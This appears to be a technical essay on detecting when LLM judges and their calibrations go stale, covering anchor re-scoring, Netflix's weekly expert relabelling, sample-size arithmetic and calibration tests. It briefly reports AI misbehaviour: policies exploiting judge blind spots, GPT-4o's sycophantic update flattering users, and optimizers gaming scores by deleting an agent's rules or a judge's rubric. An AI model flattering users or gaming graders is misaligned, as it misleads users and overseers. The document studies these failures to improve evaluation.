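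Li counts all 110 "judge" verdicts as correct attributions, although the product had also become worse in 53 of them. Li does this deliberately, because the system alarm cannot be trusted when the judge has changed. A team that gets this verdict still has to check whether the product is sound, using a new baseline for the changed judge.

With too few re-scorings, the rule can attribute a change in scores to the wrong cause. Li simulated a judge that scored 0.25 lower, with 50 anchors, one re-scoring per 20 outputs and a guard window of 50. The rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

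These results come from replaying stored scores in a different random order each time. All 60 detections are of the same version change, so they are weak evidence of how often the method would catch other changes. The summaries add a second kind of text, but the version change was the same.

### What fixed items cannot reveal

Li's proposition about fixed items matters most for a stale calibration set. Let J(x) be the judge's score for an output x, and h(x) the experts' score. The average gap on k anchors is

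(1/k) × sum of [J(a) − h(a)] over the anchors a

The gap that matters to the team is

average of [J(x) − h(x)] over outputs x from the current policy

The policy appears only in the second expression, so changes in its outputs can't affect the first. If the anchor gap moves by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed. When Li made only the outputs worse, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the judge in 2 of 60 runs, well within the 10% limit.

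For the same reason, the check can't detect that an unchanged judge has become unreliable on new outputs. In the earlier shortcut example, agreement on the old set stayed at 91.5% while agreement on current outputs fell to 71%.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of failure in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges on mathematics answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and then tested them on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. All three judge models were less accurate on the newer answers than on the older ones, under all three training methods, although the judges had not changed between the tests. Retraining the judges on the newer answers improved them.

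Li's system monitor doesn't fill this gap, because it assumes that any fall in the strong judge's score is a real fall in quality. When the judge is wrong about the new outputs, the rule can reach the wrong verdict:

| What has happened | Strong judge's scores on new outputs | Anchor gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs are worse and the judge scores them lower | Fall | Steady | System |
| The judge has become harsher | Fall | Moves | Judge |
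| The policy has learned a trick that the judge wrongly accepts | Rise | Steady | None |
| Outputs are better, but in a form that the judge wrongly rejects | Fall | Steady | System |

In the third row, a team sees rising scores and a steady judge, and will probably conclude that the product has improved. Both observations are accurate, but neither involves an expert looking at a new output. In the fourth row, the team may roll back an improvement. The rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested similarly rejected correct answers.

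### Changes that an average hides

The judge may still have changed even if the test raises no alarm. Li's betting process tracks the average gap, which can stay the same when some scores rise and others fall. When gemini-3.5-flash replaced the original judge, the average correctness score changed by only 0.008, but the two models scored 30% of the responses differently.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found larger changes of this kind. They had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on the strongest third, by 0.43. These differences largely cancelled out over the whole pool, where the average shift was 0.11 and could have been due to chance. The average shift was 0.30 on a separate set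 of 48 anchors, some of them chosen because they were clearly sound or flawed. A team's choice of items for its set can therefore affect whether an alarm goes off.

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, though it wrote a different explanation for each. Its average had also moved, so a test on the average might have detected the change, but correcting the average would not have restored the lost distinctions between proposals. Zhang and Yang suggest that a team run about 200 judge calls on labelled anchors before adopting a new version. They suggest checking first whether the scores have collapsed onto one value, then whether the ranking of items has changed more than it does when the same version scores them twice. It is safe to adjust the average and carry on only if the new version passes both checks. The direction of a shift is also hard to guess, since GPT-5.5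 was stricter than GPT-5.4 but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5.

A change confined to one topic is also hard to detect, because Li pools the anchors from all topics. Suppose the judge in the worked example becomes 0.06 more lenient only on programming questions, which make up a tenth of the anchors. The average rescaled gap then moves by 0.003 instead of 0.03, and even with the best possible bet an alarm would take more than 7,000 re-scorings. Separate tests for each topic would help, but each test would need a higher threshold and have fewer anchors.

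### Leaked items and outdated labels

If the anchors and their labels enter a new judge's training data, the judge may reproduce the labels from memory. Suppose the old judge agreed with experts on 85% of items. The new one has memorized 30% of the anchors and agrees with experts on only 80% of the rest. Its measured agreement is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80, or 86%, which is slightly higher than the old judge's even though the new judge is worse on items it hasn't memorized.

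Public datasets carry the greatest risk, and both of Li's anchor sets are public. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether language models, after answering one benchmark question, would go on to write out others that were not in their input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval and 80% of those in the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, along with their reference answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and under 1%, respectively. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of their test items, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. They caution that a model may recognize an item without having trained on it.

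A team can reduce the risk by using its own outputs as anchors and keeping the labels private. It also shouldn't use the anchors when working on the judge's prompt, because adjusting the prompt until it fits the labels has much the same effect as a leak. Leakage into the policy's training data doesn't affect re-scoring, since the judge scores stored outputs rather than new ones from the policy.

The labels can also become outdated. Suppose a company decides that medical answers must now include a warning, and its experts start failing answers that lack one. If nobody updates the judge, neither its scores on the anchors nor the labels change, so the check detects nothing even though the judge now applies the wrong standard. If someone updates the judge's prompt, its scores on the anchors fall and the check reports a changed judge, although the judge is now closer to the experts than before.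 Li acknowledges that the anchors need periodic relabelling for this reason.

Experts can change their standard when they see new outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people refine their grading criteria as they look at outputs, which it calls criteria drift. It suggests that they may need to regrade earlier work whenever the outputs change. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people who had written criteria in advance added more about formatting and readability after they saw the outputs. The study couldn't determine how much of this was a real change of standard rather than a reaction to those particular outputs. A team can check whether the standard has changed by asking experts to relabel some old items without seeing the original labels. If the new labels differ from the old ones by more than the usual difference between two experts, the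 standard has probably changed.

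## Fresh expert spot checks: Netflix's weekly relabelling

A spot check can show how a judge performs on new outputs, which re-scoring old items can't do. Netflix ran one every week while testing a feature in its mobile app, as Kong and colleagues describe in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*.

The feature adds a short explanation to a recommended title, for instance by comparing a holiday romance with one the member has already watched. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week, and three LLM judges screened them before members saw them, each checking one condition that every explanation had to meet. If a judge rejected a draft, the writing model received the judge's reason and tried again, up to three times. The system dropped any explanation that still failed. More than 75% eventually passed.

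Retries make it more likely that a bad draft passes the judges and reaches members. Suppose the judges wrongly pass 15% of bad drafts, and the model can't write a good explanation for a particular title. If it makes four independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%.

### The starting set and the weekly sample

Netflix began with about 900 human-labelled explanations. Experts had written some to show a known fault, a language model had written others to fall near the line between pass and fail, and the rest came from an early version of the production system. Raters had marked about 54% of the set as failures, although failures are far rarer among the explanations the system generates. Netflix kept passes and failures nearly balanced because it needed many failures to tune and test the judges. Kong and colleagues therefore don't treat agreement on this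 set as a measure of quality on live traffic. Only fresh samples could show how reliable the judges were on current explanations.

Each week Netflix sampled about 300 new explanations in fixed proportions from three groups: those passed without revision, those passed after revision, and those dropped by the system. Including dropped explanations meant the sample could contain the judges' wrong rejections as well as their wrong acceptances. The sample also favoured newer titles, where Netflix expected problems to appear first. At least three raters labelled each explanation under the same written guidelines, and the majority verdict became its label. Netflix then added the labelled explanations to the data it used for tuning the judges, leaving some out to keep the classes balanced.

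Netflix tracked specificity, recall and reasoning agreement, which is the share of explanations failed by human raters that the judge also rejects for the same reason. If raters fail 60 explanations, and the judge rejects 51 of them but gives the raters' reason for only 45, specificity is 85% and reasoning agreement is 75%. The reason matters because the writing model uses it to revise the draft. Another language model decides whether two reasons match, and it agreed with trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs.

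A lasting fall in the pass rate for first drafts could come from a problem with the writing model or from a harsher judge. Kong and colleagues suggest that it points to the writing model rather than the judge. The weekly labels can distinguish these causes, because a harsher judge would reject more of the explanations that raters pass.

### A bar that moves with the raters

Netflix scores each rater against the majority label, just as it scores the judge. The judge passes the weekly check on a metric if

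judge's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

and a lower score raises an alert. The bar can differ greatly between weeks, as this invented example shows:

| | An easy week | A hard week |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' scores | 0.94, 0.90, 0.86 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Bar | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Judge scoring 0.70 | Alert | No alert |

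Kong and colleagues use a moving bar so that the judge isn't penalized for items that people also find hard. A fixed bar would trigger an alert whenever the week's explanations were unusually difficult. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, for instance, labelers agreed less with one another on the trained policy's summaries.

But raters may also disagree because the guidelines don't cover a new kind of output. The rule is then easiest to pass in the weeks when the judge most needs checking. In the hard week above, a judge ten points below the average rater passes easily. A team could guard against this by adding a fixed minimum score and a separate alert for unusually large disagreement among raters.

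A standard deviation calculated from three raters is also very imprecise. Suppose raters' scores follow a normal distribution with a true standard deviation of 0.04. The calculated figure will fall between about 0.009 and 0.069 in 90% of weeks. With an average of 0.90, that puts the bar anywhere from 0.88 to 0.76 when nothing has changed. Under the same assumptions, a judge exactly as good as the raters would fall below the bar on any one metric about 11% of the time, raising a false alert in roughly one week out of nine. If the bar came from a very large group of raters, the rate would be about 2%.

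The judge has a further disadvantage, because each rater's label counts towards the majority label and the judge's does not. Suppose three raters and a judge are each right on 90% of items, and their errors are independent. A rater differs from the majority only when both other raters disagree with that rater, which happens on 9% of items. Each rater therefore agrees with the majority on 91% of items, while the judge agrees with it on 87.8%. If all four are right on 80% of items, these figures fall to 84% for each rater and 73.8% for the judge. A team can remove the raters' advantage by leaving out one rater at a time and comparing both that rater and the judge with the other two, on the items where those two agree.

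### Five weeks without an alert

No alert went off during the five-week test, either on the full samples or on the new titles alone. Three metrics and two sets of items each week make at least 30 comparisons. Based on the calculation for three raters, a judge only as good as a typical rater would be expected to trigger about three false alerts, and more once the majority's advantage is included. The lack of alerts is therefore good evidence that the judge was performing well at the time.

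This does not show that the rule would catch a judge that had become unreliable. After an alert, Netflix plans to retune the judge on the enlarged set, have people review the new rubric before it goes live, and keep the old one as a backup. This response has not been tested online, though Kong and colleagues have validated the automated part offline. They note that their experiments ran for months, so they can't say how the process would cope with changes over several years. A team can test the alert without a real failure or new labels by scoring a deliberately weakened judge, such as one with an early draft of the prompt, on a week's labelled sample.

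Reviewers of the weekly samples repeatedly found faults that the agreement figures didn't reflect. In some borderline cases, the verdict depended on how confidently the explanation was phrased. Others involved stand-up comedy, where two specials could share tags but come from very different cultural contexts. Some explanations met every requirement but were confusing or oddly worded.

Agreement can miss such faults because the raters and the judges follow the same guidelines. If no condition covers confusing wording, both will pass a confusing explanation, and the check will count that as agreement. A fault confined to one genre may be too rare to noticeably change the average. When a fault recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines and retune the judges to match them. A team that does this should also relabel the old items that the change affects.

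### How many labels a spot check needs

Suppose a grader agreed with experts on 92% of items when a team first checked it, and the team wants to know whether agreement has since fallen to 85%. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall needs

n = [(1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.92 − 0.85)]² ≈ 114

labels. This assumes that the team knows the 92% exactly. If it has to estimate both figures from samples of equal size, it needs about 256 labels for each. A sample of 300, like Netflix's, is enough to detect a fall from a known 92% to a little under 88%.

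A random sample of 114 will contain only about six outputs of a kind that makes up 5% of all outputs. If agreement on that kind falls from 92% to 50% and stays the same elsewhere, overall agreement drops by only 2.1 points, and the team would need about 1,100 random labels to detect the change. Eight labels would be enough if the team labelled only outputs of the affected kind. The chance of three or more disagreements in eight is about 2% if agreement is still 92%, and 86% if it has fallen to 50%.

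To use this shortcut, the team has to know which kind of output to examine. If it ran the same eight-label test on 20 kinds, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 35%. The team should confirm any alarm with a second sample of that kind of output before acting on it.

### Oversampling and reweighting

A team that doesn't know where the new errors are can label more outputs from the groups most likely to contain them. High-scoring outputs are one such group, because training and best-of-n selection favour outputs that the grader overrates. Unusual outputs are another, such as those that use a new format or are much longer than the items in the old set.

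An uneven sample is no longer representative, so the team must weight each labelled output by 1 divided by its probability of selection. Here is an invented example with Netflix's three groups, in which raters label 100 explanations from each:

| Group | Share of all explanations | Raters fail | Judge is wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed without revision | 60% | 3 | 3 |
| Passed after revision | 20% | 10 | 10 |
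| Dropped | 20% | 60 | 40 |

Without weights, the judge is wrong on 53 of 300 explanations, so agreement appears to be 82%. Weighting the groups by their true shares gives an error rate of 0.6 × 3% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 11.8%, and raises agreement to 88%. But weighting lowers specificity from 82% (the judge rejects 60 of the 73 explanations that raters fail in the raw sample) to 76%, because the raw sample contains too few of the bad explanations that the judge passed.

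Netflix's alert rule can compare the judge with the raters without weights, since both score the same items. But a team needs weights to estimate how many bad explanations would reach members. In the example, bad explanations make up 6.5% of the labelled items that passed but about 4.8% of all explanations that pass.

Oversampling can make the estimate of overall agreement less precise. Suppose a team gives 60 of its 114 labels to the suspect 5% of outputs described earlier, on which agreement has fallen to 50%. It will learn far more about those outputs, but the standard error of that estimate will rise from 2.8 to 3.5 points. Every output must also have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for outputs that the team never samples.

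Kim shows how to use the grader's scores on the unlabelled outputs as well. To estimate the average expert verdict, each unlabelled output counts as the grader's score, and each labelled one counts as

grader's score + (expert's label − grader's score) / probability of selection

Suppose the grader accepts an output, giving it a score of 1. The output had a one-in-ten chance of going to an expert, and the expert who sees it scores it 0. The method then counts that output as 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1, or −9. Nine similar outputs that no expert labelled count as 1 each, so the total for all ten is 0, which is correct if experts would reject all ten. On average the method gives the right answer even if the grader is badly wrong, because the team sets the probability that each output goes to an expert.

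An accurate grader reduces the number of expert labels needed. Let R² be the share of the variation in expert labels that the grader's scores explain. If the team has N graded outputs and n expert labels, its estimate is as precise as one from n* expert labels alone, where

N / n* = 1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − R²)

With 2,000 graded outputs and an R² of 0.7, about 65 labels give the same precision as 200 labels alone. Grading more outputs can't reduce the number of labels needed below 60. The team also has to take R² from earlier data, which may be out of date. If R² has fallen to 0.3, the 65 labels give only the precision of about 92. The estimate remains unbiased, but its margin of error is wider than the team planned for.

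Kim also considers labelling more outputs of the kinds on which the grader predicts experts poorly. In an example with 500 outputs of each of two kinds, R² is 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The best design needs 94 labels, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. By the same formula, labelling both kinds at an equal rate would take about 101 labels for the same precision. The example instead compares the best design with one that needs 195, which exaggerates the benefit because that design puts most of its labels where the grader is already reliable. In Kim's wider comparison with equal rates, the saving was at most 12.9%. Simple random sampling is therefore nearly as good if a team only wants the overall average. Oversampling is more useful for finding problems within a small group.

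### Looking at the result after every label

Checking an ordinary confidence interval repeatedly makes a false conclusion more likely, as with an ordinary test. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interval that stays valid however often a team checks it. As each output arrives, the method randomly determines whether a person will be asked to label it. The probability is higher where earlier labels suggest the human verdict is hard to predict, but never falls below a set minimum. The method then reweights the labels and updates the interval.

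The researchers used the method to measure how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human preferences on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The true rate was about 62%. The method needed about 870 labels to narrow the interval to a width of 0.10, or five points either way, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. Narrowing it to 0.07 took the researchers' method about 1,970 labels.

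An ordinary 95% interval calculated once from a random sample would need only about 360 labels for a width of 0.10 and 740 for 0.07. Being able to check the results at any time therefore takes roughly two and a half times as many labels. A team with a fixed weekly sample and a single weekly decision may not need to check results during the week, but it still has to allow for false alarms across weeks.

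At 300 labels a week, 870 labels would take almost three weeks, and 1,970 would take more than six. Gao, Hu and colleagues assume that the population of outputs doesn't change during that time, so their method can't test for staleness by itself. If the policy changes halfway through, there is no longer a single agreement rate to estimate. A team would have to start a new interval after each release, or use a test designed for a change of model, such as one on the average residual.

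In their simulation with three cheap judges, choosing outputs at random required far fewer expert labels than choosing those on which the judges disagreed, as many teams would naturally do. Choosing outputs about which the judges were unsure was no better than random. The method's own rule used 10.4% fewer labels than random choice to reach a width of 0.06. Disagreement is a poor guide because judges may differ on an output that experts find easy, or all make the same mistake on one that experts would reject.

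### A small set can look like a stale one

Low agreement in a spot check may also mean the original agreement figure was too high. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an LLM judge that rated directories of code from 1 to 5. On the 15 directories used to tune its prompt, the judge exactly matched the human engineers' scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched the reference scores only 51.9% of the time. If the 54 include those 15, the judge matched 12 of the 15 and 16 of the other 39 (41%).

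Staleness did not cause the gap, because the judge and the code were the same in both measurements. One cause is the small tuning set. With 12 matches out of 15, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate is about 55% to 93%, even before accounting for tuning. Wahi also adjusted the prompt to suit those directories, which would have raised agreement on them more than on others.

Part of the gap may also come from errors in the labels rather than in the judge's scores. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model labelled the other 39 after Wahi had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. The figures also come from single runs, and one passage in the paper gives the size of the tuning set as ten.

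A team can distinguish a stale set from an overfitted judge by keeping some of the old labelled items out of all tuning. If agreement is low on both these items and fresh outputs, the original figure was already wrong. If agreement is high on the held-out items but low on fresh outputs, the set has probably gone stale. Netflix adds each week's items to its tuning data, so a weekly sample is a fair test only until the judges are tuned on it.

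Faulty labels can cause a false alarm even when experts do their work well. Wahi describes a system that converted lawyers' feedback on contracts into labels by searching for a particular piece of text. When the text was missing, the system recorded that the contract had no violation, even if the reviewer's comment described one. An AI agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses was then marked wrong, and an automatic optimizer removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions to raise its score.

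A judge's agreement with human scores can also improve when the judge stops working. In another of Wahi's experiments, an optimizer replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any scores, so the software filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because a constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings. Anyone who read a few of the replies would have noticed that the scores were missing.

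### When testers' unease conflicts with the metrics

Experts may notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

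Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

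The users' response was less independent of training than it appeared, because the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and the company's A/B tests also use such ratings. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, the same bias will raise both the reward and the test result. The A/B test was therefore closer to a second proxy score than to a gold score. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

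OpenAI has since promised to give spot checks more weight and to block a release on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI describes only one release, and the testers were right about it, so we can't tell from its account how often heeding testers' concerns would delay a good model. A team could find out by recording those concerns before every release and comparing them with the outcome. When testers are uneasy, the team could also ask them to compare 100 pairs of answers from the old and new models, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and to write down what bothers them about the ones they reject.

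## Testing an old calibration on each new model with a few expert labels

A team that releases new models often wants to know how experts would rate each one, without paying them to label thousands of outputs. It can have experts label outputs from one model, use those labels to convert the judge's scores into predicted expert labels, and apply the same conversion to every later model. The conversion goes stale if the judge overrates a new model's outputs more, or less, than it overrated the old one's. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes testing the conversion on each new model with about 50 to 200 fresh expert labels.

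### Converting scores into expected labels

Landesberg and Narayan fit the conversion by isotonic regression. Among all predictions that never fall as the judge's score rises, this method finds those closest to the expert labels, measured by squared error. To calculate them, the team sorts the items by judge score. Wherever a label is lower than the one before it, the team replaces both with their average, and it continues until no falls remain. Here is an invented example with six items:

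| Judge's score | Expert's label | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The judge's scores average 0.74, while the labels and the predictions both average 0.53. Averaging neighbouring labels doesn't change their total, so the residuals on the items used for fitting always average exactly zero, however poor the judge is. Checking whether the conversion is still right on average therefore requires new labels.

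Judges often favour long answers, so the version Landesberg and Narayan recommend also accounts for length. It fits a smooth function of score and length, then applies isotonic regression to the result. In their main experiment, this raised the share of policy pairs ranked in the correct order from 91.8% to 94.4%.

### The mean residual test

For each new policy, experts label a random sample of its outputs, and the team calculates the residuals. Over all the policy's outputs,

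average residual = average expert label − average predicted label

The average residual is therefore the error in the team's estimate of the policy's quality. A one-sample t-test on the residuals of the labelled outputs checks whether that error could be zero.

Suppose 50 labels give a mean residual of −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error is 0.25/√50, or 0.035, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to −0.01. The interval excludes zero, so the old calibration fails, and the negative mean shows that the calibration overrates the new policy. With 25 labels and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from −0.18 to +0.02, which includes zero, so the calibration would pass.

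Testing several policies at once makes the test even easier to pass. Landesberg and Narayan divide the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of policies, so with four policies, only a p-value below 0.0125 counts as a failure. The 50-label example has a p-value of about 0.03, so it would pass.

Passing on a small sample is weak evidence that the calibration still holds. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a single test at the 5% level, 50 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.10, and 200 labels give the same chance of detecting a bias of 0.05. Landesberg and Narayan plan their sample sizes around differences between policies as small as 0.02, and detecting a bias that small would take about 1,200 labels. A team that needs positive evidence that the bias is small could instead require the confidence interval for the bias to lie within a tolerance such as ±0.05. With a 90% interval,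 which is standard for this kind of test, an unbiased calibration needs about 215 labels for an 80% chance of passing. Under this rule, the calibration will usually fail if the team collects too few labels.

The intervals above also leave out the error that comes from fitting the calibration to a limited number of labels. In an experiment with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, uncertainty in the calibration accounted for about 90% of the variance in the estimated quality. Landesberg and Narayan refit the calibration several times, leaving out part of the old set each time, and widen the interval based on how much the results vary.

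### Errors that cancel

Suppose the residuals average +0.2 on half of a policy's outputs and −0.2 on the other half, perhaps because the judge underrates short answers and overrates long ones. The mean residual is zero, so the calibration passes, and the estimate of the policy's average quality is correct. But the predictions for each kind of answer are off by 0.2 on average, which matters if the team uses them to choose which answers to show or as a training reward. And if long answers grow from 50% to 70% of the output, the mean residual becomes 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.08, even though the judge scores each kind of answer as before.

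Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the outputs into ten groups by score and checking the residuals in each. This will find errors that depend on the score. It will miss opposite errors on long and short answers if every group contains equal numbers of each, and 50 labels leave only five per group. The standard deviation of the residuals is easier to check and can hint at such errors. Suppose it is 0.25 among the long answers and 0.25 among the short ones, and the mean residuals of these two halves are 0.2 above and below the overall mean. Over the whole sample it is then √(0.25² + 0.2²), or 0.32. A team that had seen 0.25 on earlier policies would have reason to look at the individual residuals.

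### Five policies and one clear failure

In their main experiment, Landesberg and Narayan had five policies answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B, and they used its answers for the calibration. The clone was the same model with a different random seed. The prompt-engineered policy was told to imagine several answers and choose the one that would most improve the user's life. The premium policy was the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the unhelpful policy was told to confuse and mislead the user. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored every answer. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the labels in place of experts.

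The calibration passed for the clone, premium and prompt-engineered policies. It failed for the unhelpful policy, with a mean residual of −0.31.

If a calibration passes, Landesberg and Narayan reuse it. If it fails, the team should either recalibrate with labels from the new policy or decline to report an absolute figure for the policy's quality. A ranking may still be sound if the bias is too small to change the order. Landesberg and Narayan apply this to the unhelpful policy, which they put at 0.48 against about 0.75 for the others. They describe 0.48 as the value after correcting for the bias, but then the uncorrected value would be 0.79, which would have ranked the unhelpful policy above the rest. The argument works if 0.48 is the uncorrected value and the true one is about 0.17, which would mean that the calibrated judge's score fell only about half as much as the policy's quality did.

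A team could also add the mean residual to its estimate. Landesberg and Narayan advise against doing this by default, because it corrects only the average. But if the team needs only the average, the correction makes good use of the labels. In the 50-label example, an estimate of 0.75 would become 0.67, give or take 0.07. If the calibration passed the test with 25 labels, the team would report 0.75, even though adding the mean residual from those labels would give 0.67.

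The experiment leaves a wide range of policies untested. The three that passed were ordinary assistants of roughly similar quality, and the one that failed was extreme. None had been trained against the judge. Such training favours outputs that the judge overrates, so the mean residual would probably become more negative during training, and a pass at one checkpoint would be weak evidence that the next would pass. GPT-5 also used the same grading instructions as the judge, and any mistakes they shared would not show up in the residuals.

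### A pass can reflect unchanged quality

Landesberg and Narayan repeated the test on 257 programming problems, with unit tests in place of GPT-5. They calibrated a GPT-4o-mini judge on solutions by GPT-4o, of which 87.4% were correct:

| New policy | Correct solutions | Difference from base policy | Mean residual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with an expert prompt | 87.2% | −0.002 | Passes |
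| GPT-4o with a minimal prompt | 87.4% | 0 | Passes |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | Fails, −0.065 |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −0.314 | Fails, −0.280 |

The paper attributes the failure on GPT-4o-mini to the judge grading its own model's work. A simpler explanation is that the judge could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code. If it couldn't distinguish them at all, its calibrated prediction would be 87.4% for every solution, and the mean residual would equal the difference in the third column. For GPT-4o-mini it does, to three decimal places. The paper also reports a Youden's J of only 0.05 for judging code, which is close to guessing. Self-preference may still have played a part. The two policies that passed could have done so simply because they were as good as the base policy, so a team that sees a pass should also check that the judge's scores separate good outputs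 from bad ones in the new sample.

### Low overlap without failure

Landesberg and Narayan also measure how much the old and new policies' outputs overlap, which requires no expert labels. They calculate how improbable each output's tokens are, on average, under the new policy. An output counts as typical if its average improbability is no higher than the 90th percentile for the new policy's own outputs. Target-typicality coverage is the share of the old policy's outputs that are typical, so two identical policies should score 90%.

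| New policy | Coverage | Mean residual test |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 79.6% | Passes |
| Prompt-engineered | 49.4% | Passes |
| Premium | 19.0% | Passes |
| Unhelpful | 25.6% | Fails |

Low overlap wasn't associated with failed calibration here. The premium policy had the lowest coverage and passed. Landesberg and Narayan set a minimum coverage of 70%, and a team that treated anything lower as a sign of stale calibration would have rejected two calibrations that passed. Four policies are too few to rule out a connection, but a new policy can easily write sentences that the old one would rarely produce and still be no harder to judge.

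The 70% minimum is instead a test of whether a team can estimate a new policy's quality by reweighting the old policy's outputs, without generating new ones. In the experiment, that method ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, about as well as guessing.

The range of the judge's scores is more relevant to calibration. Isotonic regression has no data outside the range of the labelled items' scores, so it extends the nearest step. In the six-item example, it would predict 0.2 for every score below 0.50. Landesberg and Narayan decline to report a level if more than 5% of a new policy's scores fall outside the labelled range and the curve is flat at its ends. In the programming experiment, 31% of the buggy policy's solutions scored below the base policy's 10th percentile, where the calibration had few examples to learn from. That shortage may have contributed to the failure, but they report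 no such shortage for GPT-4o-mini, which also failed.

### When the share of correct answers changes

The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend still works when a new policy produces more or fewer correct answers. It subtracts the judge's false-positive rate from the share of answers the judge accepts, then divides the result by Youden's J.

Lee and colleagues use a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% (a false-positive rate of 30%) as an example. Suppose half the answers in the calibration set are correct. Of the answers the judge accepts, 75% are then correct, and of those it rejects, 12.5%. A calibration like Landesberg and Narayan's would use these two figures as its predictions. The table compares the two methods when something changes:

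| Change since calibration | Truly correct | Judge accepts | Correction formula | Old calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Fewer correct answers | 30% | 48% | 30% | 42.5% |
| Specificity falls to 50% | 50% | 70% | 67% | 56% |

In the second row, the judge treats correct and incorrect answers as before. The formula gives the right result, while the old calibration has a mean residual of −0.125. In the third row, both methods are wrong, but the formula is further off because it divides the ten-point rise in acceptance by the judge's Youden's J of 0.6, giving an error of 17 points.

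Landesberg and Narayan found the same weakness in their own method when they compared it with the formula on human preferences between pairs of answers. They set the share of positive labels in the calibration set to 30%, while it was about 51% in the test data. Their estimate was off by 0.14 on average, and the formula's by less than 0.01. When the shares matched, their method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.032 for the formula. The formula is less precise because it reduces each score to a yes or no and then divides by J, which was about 0.41 in that comparison.

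The formula also needs many labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a calibration set with 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers gives a 95% interval of about nine points either way, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of new answers. Having experts label 200 of the new policy's answers directly would give an interval of at most seven points either way. Lee and colleagues show that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected estimate is more precise than an estimate from the same number of direct labels only if both exceed about 85% and the share of correct answers isn't close to 0% or 100%. But a team can reuse the old labels for every new policy, as long as the error rates stay the same.

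A small audit can't establish that sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same. With 50 fresh labels, 25 of them for incorrect answers, a team can estimate a specificity of 70% only to within 18 points. When an old calibration fails the residual test, the team should still calculate both rates on the new sample. A large drop in either rules out the formula, but if neither has clearly changed, the team needs more labels before it can rely on the old rates.

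### What an accuracy gap can prove

Some teams watch for a simpler sign, a difference in the share of correct answers between the old and new data. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether this accuracy gap shows that a calibration will fail. Accuracy here refers to the model answering the questions, not the judge. In their main experiment, eight small open-weight judges gave the probability that each answer was correct in eight domains, including mathematics, programming and summarization. Afrin and Shihab calibrated each judge on each domain in turn and applied the result to the other seven, making 448 transfers.

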